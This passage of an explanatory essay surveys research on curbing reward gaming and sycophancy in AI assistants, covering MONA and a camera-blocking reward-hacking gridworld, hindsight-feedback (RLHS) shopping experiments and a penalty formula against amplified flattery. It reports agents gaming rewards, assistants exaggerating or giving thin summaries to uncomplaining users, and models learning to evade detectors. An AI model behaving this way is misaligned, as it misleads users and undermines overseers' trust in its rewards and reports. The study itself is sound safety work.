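The overseer must not base approval on how things turn out. When the researchers replaced the overseer's judgement with the results of letting a fixed copy of the model finish the task, the hints about nationality returned. Good overseers may also be hard to build. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, used a small simulated world where an agent can block a camera and collect its reward twice. In the original data, ordinary training led to this trick 91.5 per cent of the time, while MONA with a perfect overseer never did. With the best overseer model Heath trained, the agent also avoided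 the trick, but it completed the task as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time, compared with 99.9 per cent with the perfect overseer. These runs were very short, so the agent may have avoided the trick mainly because it had learned very little.

A company can measure the effects of its system over a long period and still train the system on a short horizon, so that it does not plan ahead. The long measurement matters because a test of a month or two missed most of the harm in Pandora's advertising experiment. Once past experiments have shown that extra advertisements drive listeners away over a year, an overseer can give the system a lower score for an extra advertisement on the day the advertisement plays.

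MONA's overseer has to know what each step will mean for the user, but doesn't need to measure the user's patience. The paper says the method can't prevent a model from gaming its reward in a single step, and gives sycophancy as an example. A thin summary is also a single step, so MONA will reward it if the overseer judges it by whether Daniel is likely to object.

### Asking the user later

A single step can earn too much reward because the person judging it doesn't yet know its consequences. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, train models on judgements that people make after seeing what happened. They distinguish two estimates of how well a conversation served the user:

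- foresight value: the user's expected benefit, given what the user believes after the conversation
- hindsight value: the user's expected benefit, given a model of the world that doesn't depend on what the assistant told the user

Suppose a customer who needs 8K resolution gains 1 from buying a television that has it and loses 1 from buying one that doesn't. If the assistant makes the customer 90 per cent sure that a set has 8K, the foresight value of buying it is 0.8. If the true chance is 10 per cent, the hindsight value is −0.8. An assistant gains by exaggerating if it is trained on foresight value, but not if it is trained on hindsight value.

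Waiting for real consequences would be slow and could harm people, so Liang and colleagues simulated them. A large language model played a customer, chose a product, learned whether it met the customer's needs, and then judged the conversation. The researchers trained one shopping assistant on these later judgements and another on immediate ones, then tested both on 200 people. Satisfaction ratings straight after the conversation were almost the same, at 3.69 and 3.74 out of 5. Once buyers learned whether the product met their requirements, the ratings were 3.71 for the assistant trained on later judgements and 2.65 for the other. The regret rate, based on whether buyers would return the product, was 23 per cent for the assistant trained on later judgements and 64 per cent for the other.

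This helps people who seem tolerant only because they lack information, like the insurance customers who renewed without knowing that their price was high. It does less for someone who knows that the service is poor and puts up with it, because that person may also rate it leniently afterwards. It also catches only harm that the simulation or later events reveal. Daniel might never learn that his summary left out the repairs clauses if nothing in the flat breaks.

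The MONA paper objects to this kind of feedback for a different reason. Judging by outcomes can reward a multi-step plan that works for reasons the judge doesn't understand, as happened with the loan applications. The two methods address different failures, and an assistant could have both. One compromise would be to show the judge what a summary left out and how that could hurt a tenant, without waiting to see what happens to Daniel.

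*Position* (2026) argues that AI companies should offer at least one opt-in mode trained on longer-term results, such as less regret and steady progress towards the user's goals. The users most likely to tolerate an assistant's default behaviour seem the least likely to look for another setting, so they could benefit least.

### Asking someone else

An outside rater has no stake in the conversation and doesn't share Daniel's patience. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) conjecture that training also becomes less sycophantic if the answers are rated by outsiders rather than by the people who wrote the questions, but they didn't test this. Their reasoning is that people may prefer answers that match their own beliefs, so a person who holds a mistaken belief and also rates the answers will tend to reward agreement.

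Training amplifies whatever its reward favours. In one study's mathematical model, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr) and then rescales, where r is the answer's reward and β measures how hard the company trains. A behaviour becomes more common if answers that show it have a higher average value of e^(βr) than answers that don't. In the same study, publicly available reward models gave higher scores on average to agreeing answers than to correcting ones for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of questions in which the user suggested something false.

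The paper also derives the smallest penalty that stops a behaviour from becoming more common. It is (1/β) × log(m₁/m₀), where m₁ is the average of e^(βr) over answers that show the behaviour and m₀ is the average over the rest. If m₁ is smaller than m₀, no penalty is needed.

The same formula applies to thin summaries. Suppose an assistant initially gives every user thin summaries 20 per cent of the time, and β is 1. The reward for a thin summary is 0.6 higher than for a full one with Daniel, and 0.6 lower with typical users. Training raises Daniel's share of thin summaries to 31 per cent and lowers everyone else's to 12. The smallest penalty on thin summaries that keeps Daniel's share from rising above 20 per cent is 0.6.

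Shapira and colleagues point out that calculating a separate penalty for each prompt takes too much computation at scale, and suggest a single penalty that holds the average steady. This would not protect tolerant users from thin summaries. If 5 per cent of users are like Daniel, the overall share of thin summaries falls from 20 to 13 per cent, so the formula gives a penalty of zero and Daniel still gets more thin summaries than before. A company would have to identify the users who rarely complain and apply the limit to them separately. It would also need a reliable way to detect thin work, and training might then teach the model to evade that detection.

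Outside judges also have weaknesses. *From Preference Data to Personalization* found that they can reward flattery, and the filters that Williams and colleagues tried let borderline harm through. Training too hard against any learned judge can also backfire. *CharacterFlywheel* describes a version of a chatbot whose replies the developers' reward model rated higher 70.7 per cent of the time, yet users engaged with it less. The developers now aim to keep that figure below 65 per cent.

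In the most promising arrangement for Daniel, the assistant would learn what he wants from his messages, and an outside judge would check the summary against the lease to decide whether it provides that. The assistant would then not be rewarded for his silence. The judge wouldn't need to know how patient Daniel is, but it would need to know what he was trying to find out. If he says only "summarise this", the judge has to guess whether he wants the whole lease or just the rent, so it may be worth asking him one question.
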